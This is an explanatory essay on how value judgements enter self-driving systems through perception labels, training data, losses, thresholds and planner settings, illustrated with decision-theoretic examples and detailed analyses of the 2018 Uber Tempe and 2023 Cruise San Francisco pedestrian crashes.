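# Whether moral distinctions belong in a system's perception or in its decisions

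## Where a value can enter between sensor data and action

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human at the controls. Like any machine that acts among people, it has to treat some things with more care than others. It should brake hard for a child in the lane but not for a plastic bag, since braking hard could get the car hit from behind. Engineers can build that difference into perception, which turns sensor data into a description of what is there, into the planner, which chooses an action from that description, or into both. Where the difference belongs is a question of both engineering and ethics, and it also arises for language models that answer requests and programs that learn what people value.

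A small, pale object drifts into a self-driving car's lane at dusk. It could be a bag or a child in a light coat. The car drives on, and the object turns out to be a child. Three failures could explain this, and they need different repairs even though they look the same to a bystander. The perception system may have had no label for children, it may have had one but rated a child too unlikely to report, or it may have reported "possibly a child" to a planner whose settings put a smooth ride first.

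### The driving chain

The usual design has four main parts: perception, prediction, planning and control (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*). Data flow from the sensors (upstream) to the brakes and steering (downstream). Autoware, an open-source driving system with public documentation, shows concretely what each part passes to the next.

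Detection, the first stage, uses camera images, radar returns and lidar point clouds (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) to mark each object with a box that has a position and a size. Classification gives each box a label from the category set, the fixed list of labels the system can use. One neural network often does both jobs. Tracking links the boxes over time, so each object keeps an identity and gets an estimated speed. Prediction takes the tracked objects and a map and, in Autoware's *Perception component design*, produces possible future paths with a probability for each. The planner chooses a path and a speed for the car, and control turns these into steering and braking.

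How much information the planner receives about the object at dusk depends on the format of the handover. An older version of Autoware's *Planning* documentation lists, for each object, the probability that it exists, a set of labels with a probability for each, its position and motion, and its predicted paths. Such a message could carry a 5% chance of "pedestrian" through to the planner. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) describes a typical interface that passes on only the most likely state of each object. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) traces part of the loss to steps such as thresholding, which discards whatever falls below a cut-off. Passing on a network's representation, the internal numbers that encode its input, avoids those steps.

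Autoware has a second route from sensors to planner that does not use labelled objects. Its obstacle segmentation picks out the lidar points that the vehicle must avoid or stop for, including those from trees, walls, kerbs and cardboard on the road. The design document excludes grass, smoke, newspapers and plastic bags, so someone had to decide that a car may drive through a plastic bag but not a cardboard box.

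### Where the values come in

That decision is easy to overlook because it is part of a list of object types. There are similar decisions in the category set, the training data, the training loss, the detection threshold, the default for unknown objects, and the planner's cost function and priorities.

A value can enter through the set of categories a detector can output. Autoware's detectors have twelve labels, including "pedestrian", "animal", "hazard" and "unknown", but no "child". The research data that many detectors learn from start with finer distinctions. For *nuScenes* (2019), a dataset of street scenes from Boston and Singapore, annotators used 23 labels and separated children from adults. The detection benchmark built on it has only ten. It merges child, adult, construction worker and police officer into "pedestrian", and it maps strollers, wheelchairs and personal mobility devices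 to "void", so detectors aren't tested on them. The team says it merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. A rule that keeps common classes tends to drop people who are rare on the road, regardless of how easily they get hurt, even if nobody thought that a wheelchair user matters less.

Such choices spread to other datasets. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) counts nuScenes among the most widely used datasets in automated driving and traces its conventions through later ones. One of these, *DrivIng* (2026), converted its labels to the nuScenes format and assigned both of its pedestrian categories to "human.pedestrian.adult", so any child in the original recordings is now labelled as an adult.

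Training data raise a similar issue, since a network learns only from the people somebody recorded and labelled. The nuScenes team discarded boxes that contained no lidar or radar points, reasoning that the objects were probably hidden or far away. Fong and colleagues report that, for a companion set of images, the team chose about 75% of the pictures for their difficulty, with a particular focus on rare classes such as bicycles. The team thus put effort into including people whom a random sample would have largely missed.

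A loss is a number that measures how bad an error or action is. Training adjusts a network to make its total loss small, so a missed pedestrian and a missed traffic cone count equally in training if they have the same loss. Benchmark scores have a comparable effect, because developers keep the models that score well. Half of the nuScenes detection score comes from average precision, a measure of how reliably a detector finds objects, averaged equally over ten object classes. A ten-point gain on traffic cones therefore raises the score as much as a ten-point gain on pedestrians. The nuScenes paper makes an explicit judgement about harm in its tracking measures, stating that many short breaks in a track may be more acceptable than missing an object for several seconds.

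A detector reports an object when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate, the share of real pedestrians the detector fails to report, but produces more false alarms. Researchers disagree about who should set the threshold.

When perception detects an object but gives it no useful label, a default setting determines how the car responds. Autoware's *Road User Stop* describes a module that stops the car for people on or near its path. By default, it covers pedestrians and bicycles but not motorcycles or unknown objects. According to the documentation, the module may fail to stop the car as expected if an object is misclassified. Under these defaults, a child labelled "unknown" loses the protection designed for people on foot, although Autoware's module for static obstacles has a separate sideways margin for unknown objects.

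The planner's settings then determine what the car gives up to avoid a collision. The Road User Stop module suppresses sudden stops by default. Autoware's *Crosswalk* module has an option that cancels a stop if it would require braking beyond a set limit. Perception sometimes mistakes a tree or a pole for a pedestrian, which makes the car brake abruptly, so another option in this module makes the car ignore a stationary pedestrian who newly appears at a crossing with traffic lights. This planning setting compensates for a perception error, but it also makes the car ignore a real person who has just come into view and is standing still.

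Shah and colleagues use a planner that minimises a weighted sum of departure from a reference path, departure from reference speeds, and abrupt changes of control. Collision avoidance is a separate constraint. The car must stay out of a region around each road user that is large enough to contain the user's future position with a chosen probability, which is the same for every road user. When the team shrank the predicted uncertainty to a quarter, the car's progress rose from 0.60 to 0.70 of an expert driver's, and the average time to collision fell from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds, though with wide error margins. The planner therefore has one number that sets the trade-off between speed and safety, but none that distinguishes a child from a lorry.

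A planner can also rank its aims instead of adding them up. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of prioritized rules, each of which measures how badly an outcome violates it. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives examples such as keeping clear of pedestrians, staying in lane and reaching the goal. One rule can rank above another, equal to it, or have no defined rank relative to it. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a small loss of clearance, but this cannot happen if clearance strictly outranks comfort. Related decisions can be made far apart. The rulebook work openly states the priority of pedestrians, while a conversion table in nuScenes, which nuTonomy also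 produced, determines who counts as a pedestrian for a benchmark.

### Three uses of the category "child"

Whether a system should label children depends on what the label is for. One use is to predict movement. A child may run into the road where an adult would wait, and a predictor that has the label can allow for this. *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data* examines which components of a predictor should differ between broader classes of road user, namely vehicles, pedestrians and riders.

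The label can also help to estimate injury. Pedestrians and cyclists are vulnerable road users, people without a vehicle body for protection, and the harm that a given impact does to them depends on the body it hits. Both of these uses concern facts, which crash records and observation can correct. It is a different matter to give a child's safety extra weight, so that the car would accept more danger to an adult in order to spare a child the same danger. That is a moral claim, and no amount of crash data will settle it. (Philosophers speak of moral salience when a feature stands out as one that matters morally to what should be done, and they dispute whether people see such features or judge them afterwards.)

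A product keeps the three apart:

$$L(a,c) = q(a,c) \times s(c) \times w(c)$$

Here L is the loss of taking action a when the object is of kind c, q is the probability that the action ends in a collision, s is the severity of the injury, and w is the moral weight. In an invented example, driving past at a certain distance carries a 2% risk of hitting an adult and a 6% risk of hitting a child, with injury severities of 100 and 150. With w = 1 for both, the loss is 2 for the adult and 9 for the child. The car should therefore leave much more room when passing the child, even though the designer has not favoured either person.

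One way to avoid weighing people by age is to delete "child" from the category set, but this also removes information that predicts movement and injury. Setting w to 1 in the planner removes only the weight. Perception could also pass on height and speed without an age label. This would preserve some of the factual information, but a designer could still reintroduce a preference by attaching a weight to height.

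### The child and the bag in numbers

For acting on an uncertain description, decision theory has a standard rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applies to classifiers. For a car it reads:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, L(a,c)$$

Here x is the sensor data, c is one of the things the object could be, and p(c|x) is the probability that the object is c, given the data. L(a,c) is the loss from taking action a, one of the available actions, if the object is c. The sum is the average loss to expect from action a, and "arg min" picks the action with the smallest sum, which is called a*.

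Suppose the object at dusk has a 5% chance of being a child and a 95% chance of being a bag. Hitting a child has a loss of 10,000. Hard braking has a loss of 50, for the discomfort and the risk of being hit from behind. For simplicity, we assume that braking always prevents the car from hitting the object.

| Action | Loss if a child | Loss if a bag | Expected loss at p(child) = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
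| Drive on | 10,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Brake hard | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The car brakes even though "bag" is nineteen times as likely as "child". It should brake whenever the probability p of a child is above 0.005, or one in 200, which is the break-even point where p × 10,000 = 50. Elkan's own example is a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

Elkan points out that multiplying every loss by the same number changes no decision, so the designer doesn't have to assign a monetary value to a child's life. The designer does have to choose the ratio between the losses. This example counts the harm of 200 needless hard stops as equal to that of one collision with a child. Anyone who thinks 200 is too high or too low is disagreeing about a value and can say so.

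The rule also shows when a second look is useful. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes judging perception uncertainty by whether resolving it would change the plan. If the car could identify the object with certainty, it would brake only for a child, and the expected loss would fall from 50 to 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Finding out whether the object is a bag or a newspaper would not reduce the expected loss, because the plan would be the same for both.

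If perception passes on only its most probable label, "bag", the planner computes an expected loss of zero for driving on, and the car drives on. The mistake is in the label, which already contains a decision; the planner's losses and arithmetic were correct. Elkan observes that a two-class learner trained for accuracy in effect decides at a probability of 0.5. That threshold would be correct if mistaking a child for a bag were only as bad as mistaking a bag for a child. Passing on only the label has raised the threshold from 0.005 to 0.5, and probably nobody chose the higher value.

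Suppose instead that perception reports p(child) = 0.001 when the true figure is 0.05. The expected loss of driving on is now 10, which is less than the 50 for braking, so again the car does not brake. The interface is fine here, but the probabilities are badly calibrated, so they do not match how often a child is actually present. The planner's designer could compensate by raising the loss for hitting a child above 50,000, which works if perception understates the danger by a steady factor. But where a reported 0.001 is accurate, the same setting makes the car brake hard about a thousand times for each real child. If perception reports zero, no finite loss for hitting a child will make the car brake.

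Elkan also describes an upstream fix, changing the proportions of the training data. For a learner that decides at 0.5, moving the effective threshold to p* means multiplying the number of negative examples, here the bags, by p*/(1 − p*). At a threshold of 0.005, this keeps one bag out of every 199. Elkan advises against the method, arguing that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. He recommends learning probabilities from the data as they are and applying the losses afterwards. The argument dates from 2001 and does not cover the neural networks in today's detectors, but the separation it recommends is still attractive because the probabilities from perception and the losses used by the planner can each be tested against their own standard.

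There is limited evidence that passing richer information from perception to later stages improves driving itself. Shah and colleagues connected two predictors to the same planner in simulation: HAICU, which takes in class probabilities, and Trajectron++, which has a nearly identical design but does not use them. With predictions reaching eight seconds ahead, HAICU scored 0.79 for overall driving, Trajectron++ scored 0.55, and a crude baseline that assumes constant speed scored 0.72. However, the simulated scenarios did not include class probabilities, so HAICU had to run without them. It also predicted other road users' positions less accurately than Trajectron++, and scored higher because it assigned more sensible probabilities to where they might go. The result supports passing on realistic uncertainty about movement, but does not show how much it would help to also pass on, for example,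 a 5% probability that a road user is a child.

### What the planner cannot repair

Raising a loss or changing a default can correct many upstream errors, but not all of them. Perception turns sensor data x into a representation f(x). If f(x₁) = f(x₂) for two scenes x₁ and x₂, then every policy that depends only on f treats them alike, however good its values are. This is true even of a policy that chooses at random, because the odds of each action are the same in both scenes.

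In an invented example, a fleet's perception system labels 1,000 objects "bag". Of these, 980 have a probability of 0.0001 of being a child, and 20, which look like the object at dusk, have a probability of 0.05. Each hard stop counts as a loss of 50, and hitting a child as a loss of 10,000. If the planner receives the probabilities, it brakes only for the 20, for a total expected loss of 1,000 + 980 = 1,980. If it receives only the label, it must either brake for all the objects, for a loss of 50,000, or brake for none, for an expected loss of 10,980. Braking for none is then the better choice, even for a designer who knows exactly how often an object labelled "bag" is a child. Withholding the probabilities therefore adds 9,000 to the expected loss, and no setting in the planner can remove that increase. Braking for every "bag" would protect the children, but it would take 1,000 hard stops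 to protect about one child.

The limit holds only for policies with no other source of information, and planners usually have one, such as a map. Elkan proves a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate (how common the class is) changes. Suppose a detector learned from roads where 1% of such objects are children, and it reports a probability of 0.001 that an object is a child. Outside a playground, where the share is 10%, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.011, and the car should brake. The correction works because it adds a fact that the representation lacked. It assumes that children and bags look the same in both places, and that the detector has not already taken the location into account.

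A distinction may be missing from a representation, or it may be present there and unused. To check whether it is present, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a network's representation. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The researcher runs many labelled scenes through the finished network, records the internal numbers h at one layer, and fits a simple function, ŷ = g(Wh + b), that guesses the label ("child" or "not a child", say) from h. Training changes only the weights W and the offset b, while the network and g, which turns the result into a prediction, stay fixed. If the probe guesses well on new scenes, the representation contains the information, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that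 later computation may never use it. A poor score doesn't prove that the information is absent, since *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites cases in which a non-linear probe recovered structure more accurately than a linear one. A probe also needs a baseline, because the property may be easy to read from the raw input. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), which probed driving models for what surrounding vehicles would do next, therefore reports how far each probe beat one trained directly on the input.

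## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle, according to Marquette University Law School's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All* (2020). An experimental automated driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, at about 44 mph. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

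The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out what the software recorded. Its final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adds exact speeds and an analysis of the causes. Together, the reports show how perception described Herzberg from moment to moment and what the later stages did with each description.

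### From first detection to impact

Radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. She had left the central reservation and was walking from the car's left to its right, towards its lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
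| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
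| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Before the emergency, the car had slowed slightly for a right turn on its planned route, not in response to Herzberg.

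### How a label decided the prediction

Uber's perception software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The prediction software used this label to predict the object's movement. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's way. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could still project a path from their measured speed and direction if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

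The software also predicted an object's path from its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it. Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it stopped using that history and treated her as an object that had just appeared.

The rows from 4.2 to 2.5 seconds show the effect. When the label changed to "vehicle", the object had no history under that label, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was. A few tenths of a second later, the software had a short history to combine with a vehicle's usual goal, and it predicted that the object would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car. When the label changed again, the software went back to predicting that the object would stay still. The same thing happened after the change to "bicycle", and neither prediction, stationary or moving, put the object in the car's lane.

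Meanwhile, Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. The lane widths in the final report imply that she covered roughly 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 metres per second. A tracker that ignored labels and extended a straight line through her successive positions would have predicted that she would enter the car's lane. The sensors had therefore supplied the necessary information, but the software lost it between perception and prediction. The planner received either "standing still" or "travelling along the left lane", and neither gave a reason to brake.

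At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system again labelled Herzberg "other" and treated her as a stationary object. She was now partly in the car's lane, and the planner set a path around her to the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, the car no longer had room to pass her there.

The NTSB does not explain why the label kept changing. Part of the reason may be that a person pushing a bicycle has features of two of the software's categories. Whatever the reason, an uncertain label should have lowered the system's confidence about what the object was without erasing its record of where the object had been.

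### Could the software recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk?

News reports in November 2019 gave a simpler explanation. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers, people who cross where the law does not allow it. McCausland (2019), in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, quoted an NTSB document as stating that the car could not "classify an object as a pedestrian unless that object was near a crosswalk". The claim also appears in IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. If the claim is right, Uber had built a traffic rule into the car's perception, and the car would not classify a person who broke that rule as a pedestrian.

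The journalists' wording came from the investigators, whose automation report and final report both contain a similar sentence. The NTSB wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

But the same two reports also say how the software treated pedestrians away from crosswalks, which is hard to reconcile with that sentence. It withheld a goal and, if the label persisted, projected a path from their observed movement. The reports would have had no such treatment to explain if the label could not apply there. The final report's analysis is also clearer than the sentence in its factual section. In the analysis, the NTSB wrote that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. It listed the wrong label,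 the discarded history and the missing goal as separate reasons for the wrong prediction, and attributed the wrong label to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

The analysis is more reliable because it fits the detailed account of how the software worked. The sentence containing "because" probably combines two separate failures. The software did not recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it would have had no goal for her even if it had.

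This affects the choice of repair. A perception system that cannot apply the label "pedestrian" in the middle of a block needs different training or different categories. If it can apply the label but the prediction software doesn't allow for the possibility that such a person might cross, the repair belongs in prediction. Uber's engineers had used a rule about where people ought to cross to forecast, in the prediction software, where they would cross. Arizona law requires pedestrians outside crosswalks to give way to vehicles, but it also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway.

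Uber knew that the forecast was often wrong. Its prediction software left out jaywalkers. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that the company trained its operators on jaywalking, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### The suppressed braking

The errors so far explain why the car detected the danger late, but not why it hardly slowed afterward. Uber's software defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Engineers call this rate of change jerk, and limiting it makes a ride smoother.

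When the software recognised an emergency, it first held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but got no warning that the second had begun. If the danger remained and braking within the limits could prevent the collision, the car braked up to those limits. If such braking could not prevent it, the car sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

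Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the suppression because false alarms would have made the car brake or swerve violently when there was no hazard. That is a real problem, and the NTSB accepted that a short suppression can be reasonable in a system under development. The rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable is much harder to defend, because it treats a collision at 39 mph as no worse than one at 16. In the loss L = q × s × w, the rule accounts for whether a collision will happen (q) but not for how badly it will injure someone (s).

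The figure of 16 mph comes from a calculation that is not the NTSB's. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was moving at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 23 metres from the point of collision. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that instant, its speed v on reaching that point would have been

$$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad} = \sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 23} \approx 7.1 \text{ m/s}$$

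where v₀ is the starting speed, a the braking and d the distance. That is about 16 mph, and an impact at that speed carries roughly a sixth of the energy of one at 39. The calculation ignores any delay in the brakes, and it ignores the limit on jerk, which turns out to matter a great deal. At 5 m/s³ the car needs 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², longer than it had. The same kind of arithmetic gives rough figures for other settings:

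| Response to the emergency | Speed at impact (mph) |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 |
| Braking at 7 m/s² after the one-second suppression, no jerk limit | about 37 |
| Braking at once, with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | about 34 |
| Braking at once, with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | about 22 |
| Braking at once at 7 m/s², no jerk limit | about 16 |

The car was already slowing gently for its turn, so the true figures could differ by a few miles per hour, but their order is clear enough. A setting that exists mainly for smoothness makes more difference here than the phrase "maximum braking" suggests. The 7 m/s² cap was also a choice, since Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. At that rate, by the same arithmetic and ignoring delay, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of Herzberg.

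Slowing down also gives a pedestrian time to get clear. If the car had braked immediately at 7 m/s², it would have reached her path about half a second later, and at her pace she would have walked nearly another metre. We can't tell from these figures whether that would have been enough.

When the software withheld the brakes, its label for the pedestrian was "bicycle". The label was wrong, but it still identified a vulnerable road user. The NTSB describes no exception to the emergency rules for vulnerable road users or for anything else. The planner therefore had a description that should have been enough to justify braking hard, but its own settings prevented it.

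### The operator and the company

The suppression made sense only if a human was watching the road. In its final report, the NTSB named the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because of distraction by a personal phone. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, which was enough time to avoid the collision.

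The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by failing to assess its safety risks adequately, supervising its operators poorly, and doing too little about automation complacency, the decline in attention that sets in when people monitor a machine that rarely fails. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also listed two other contributing factors, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

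Uber's engineers assumed that an alert person would catch what the software suppressed, so some of the company's lapses bore directly on the software's design. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator, partly so that it could run more cars. The division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber therefore had the means to check the engineers' assumption, and its own records gave reason to doubt it.

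In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors expert Marc Green objects to how the NTSB ranked these causes. He argues that it rightly stressed the inevitable loss of vigilance on a route the operator had already ridden dozens of times, but then inexplicably named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as a mere contributor. His objection has force, since the NTSB itself concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. But streaming a programme for the length of a trip is more than letting one's mind wander, and the NTSB does not assign legal fault. The operator later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment, according to Visual Expert, the website that carries Green's analysis.

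### Which change would have been enough?

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, with two people in each car and a camera system that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. Its revised software kept an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and could treat a pedestrian as intending to cross in the middle of a block. The software no longer suppressed braking, and it braked to reduce the severity of a crash it could not prevent. Its jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.

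At the NTSB's request, Uber estimated what difference this would have made by running the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. In the simulation, the system correctly labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path, began to brake more than four seconds before that time, and avoided the collision. Uber was testing its own product on a case it already knew. The new version also contained other changes, so the result cannot show which one made the difference, though the NTSB's account of the old software allows at least a partial answer.

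Neither of the two obvious changes to braking would have reduced the impact speed much alone. Without the suppression, the car would still have calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that it could not avoid the collision within its limits, and would have slowed down gently. With the suppression in place but with permission to brake for a milder impact, it would have started to brake hard 0.2 seconds before impact and hit Herzberg at about 37 mph. A large reduction in speed would have required removing both rules and raising the jerk limit. Uber reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed the suppression, but it was then driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the effect on false alarms at 45 mph remains unknown.

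Volvo's own emergency braking could well have saved Herzberg. The XC90 came with a system that detects pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank commands from two sources. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get past, and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed for which Volvo had specified the pedestrian function. The result is supported by a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, in which the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it. In Volvo's simulation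 the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, hardly earlier than when Uber's software recognised the emergency, so braking could have prevented her death even after such late recognition.

Further upstream, the most promising single repair is to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. The software could then have predicted Herzberg's path from her several seconds of sideways movement across the road, even while it kept relabelling her. The NTSB does not report how the software weighed an object's history against its goal, and the lane-following goal of a "vehicle" might still have outweighed a few recorded positions. By a rough calculation, a correct prediction 2.2 seconds before impact would have let the car stop short of her within its ordinary limits on braking and jerk. It might also have helped to treat objects labelled "other" as possible people. That policy came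 up again after Cruise's crash in San Francisco in 2023.

A stable and correct label would probably have worked too. As long as the label persisted, the old software could use a pedestrian's observed movement to predict their path away from a crosswalk. Adding jaywalking as a possible goal, the change suggested in the headlines, would have achieved nothing by itself, because that goal applies only to objects the software has already labelled pedestrians, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

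## Cruise's pedestrian-dragging crash in San Francisco, 2023

In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise was mostly owned by General Motors. Unlike Uber's software, which never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian five years earlier, Cruise's software labelled the woman correctly for more than half a minute, but it lost track of her two seconds before the car hit her.

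At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets. When the light changed, both accelerated towards the crosswalk on the far side. A woman stepped into it from the right, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

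Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the crash's technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing with California's utilities commission, with parts of Exponent's redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the Carnegie Mellon engineer Koopman (2024), merges the two reports' timelines into one, which this table draws on.

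| Seconds from impact | Car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | | Software labels the woman a pedestrian and starts tracking her |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the car's lane |
| −4.8 | | Predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | | Steady tracking ends |
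| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) ahead |
| −0.41 | | Software predicts an imminent collision |
| −0.3 | | Last correct label |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | Front bumper hits her; software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | | The car moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

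### Decisions made while the label was right

The car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane. A learned prediction model had correctly estimated that she would be gone before the car arrived. Koopman objects that Cruise's planner responded to this confident prediction by speeding up, which left less time to react if something went wrong. California's vehicle code requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care, and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary for the pedestrian's safety.

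The lost time mattered because the car could have stopped before reaching her if it had held 13.5 mph once she was out of its lane. A rough calculation from the published speeds, which is not Exponent's or Koopman's, puts the car about 13 metres from her when she landed in front of it. Even with the same delay before braking, it could have stopped with a few metres to spare.

The planner also failed to respond when, from 4.8 seconds before impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. Exponent found that it checked each path against the car's own route but did not check whether the woman and the Nissan might collide with each other. Since perception had produced the right label and prediction both paths, the repair belonged in the planner, which could have slowed the car as a precaution.

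Cruise staff later called such a scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, replies that it is quite foreseeable for a car to hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. Two 2026 crashes involving Waymo, another robotaxi operator, support this. In Miami Beach in July, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stopped Waymo, according to the crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026). In Dallas in August, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

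Cruise's car had another chance to avoid hitting the woman when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that a braking request at that moment would have prevented contact, even allowing for the lag in the brakes. The software sent its request about half a second later, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. Koopman accepts that a real system may need some time to respond, but thinks even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced the harm.

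Exponent nevertheless concluded that the Cruise car might have been unable to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to detect the collision, decide and send the braking request.

### A run-over recorded as a side impact

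After the bumper touched the woman, a separate collision detection system assessed what kind of object the car had hit and which side of the car had hit it, estimated the severity, and chose a response. To find the point of impact, it used the object's last position from the tracking software. At that moment the lidar sensors detected only one of her legs, which was raised and bent out towards the next lane. The system placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

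A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The system ranked a side impact as less severe and responded with an "outermost lane stop", which takes the car out of traffic. This maneuver is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a further crash. That can make sense after a light side impact, since a car stopped in a traffic lane could be hit, but in this case the woman was under the car.

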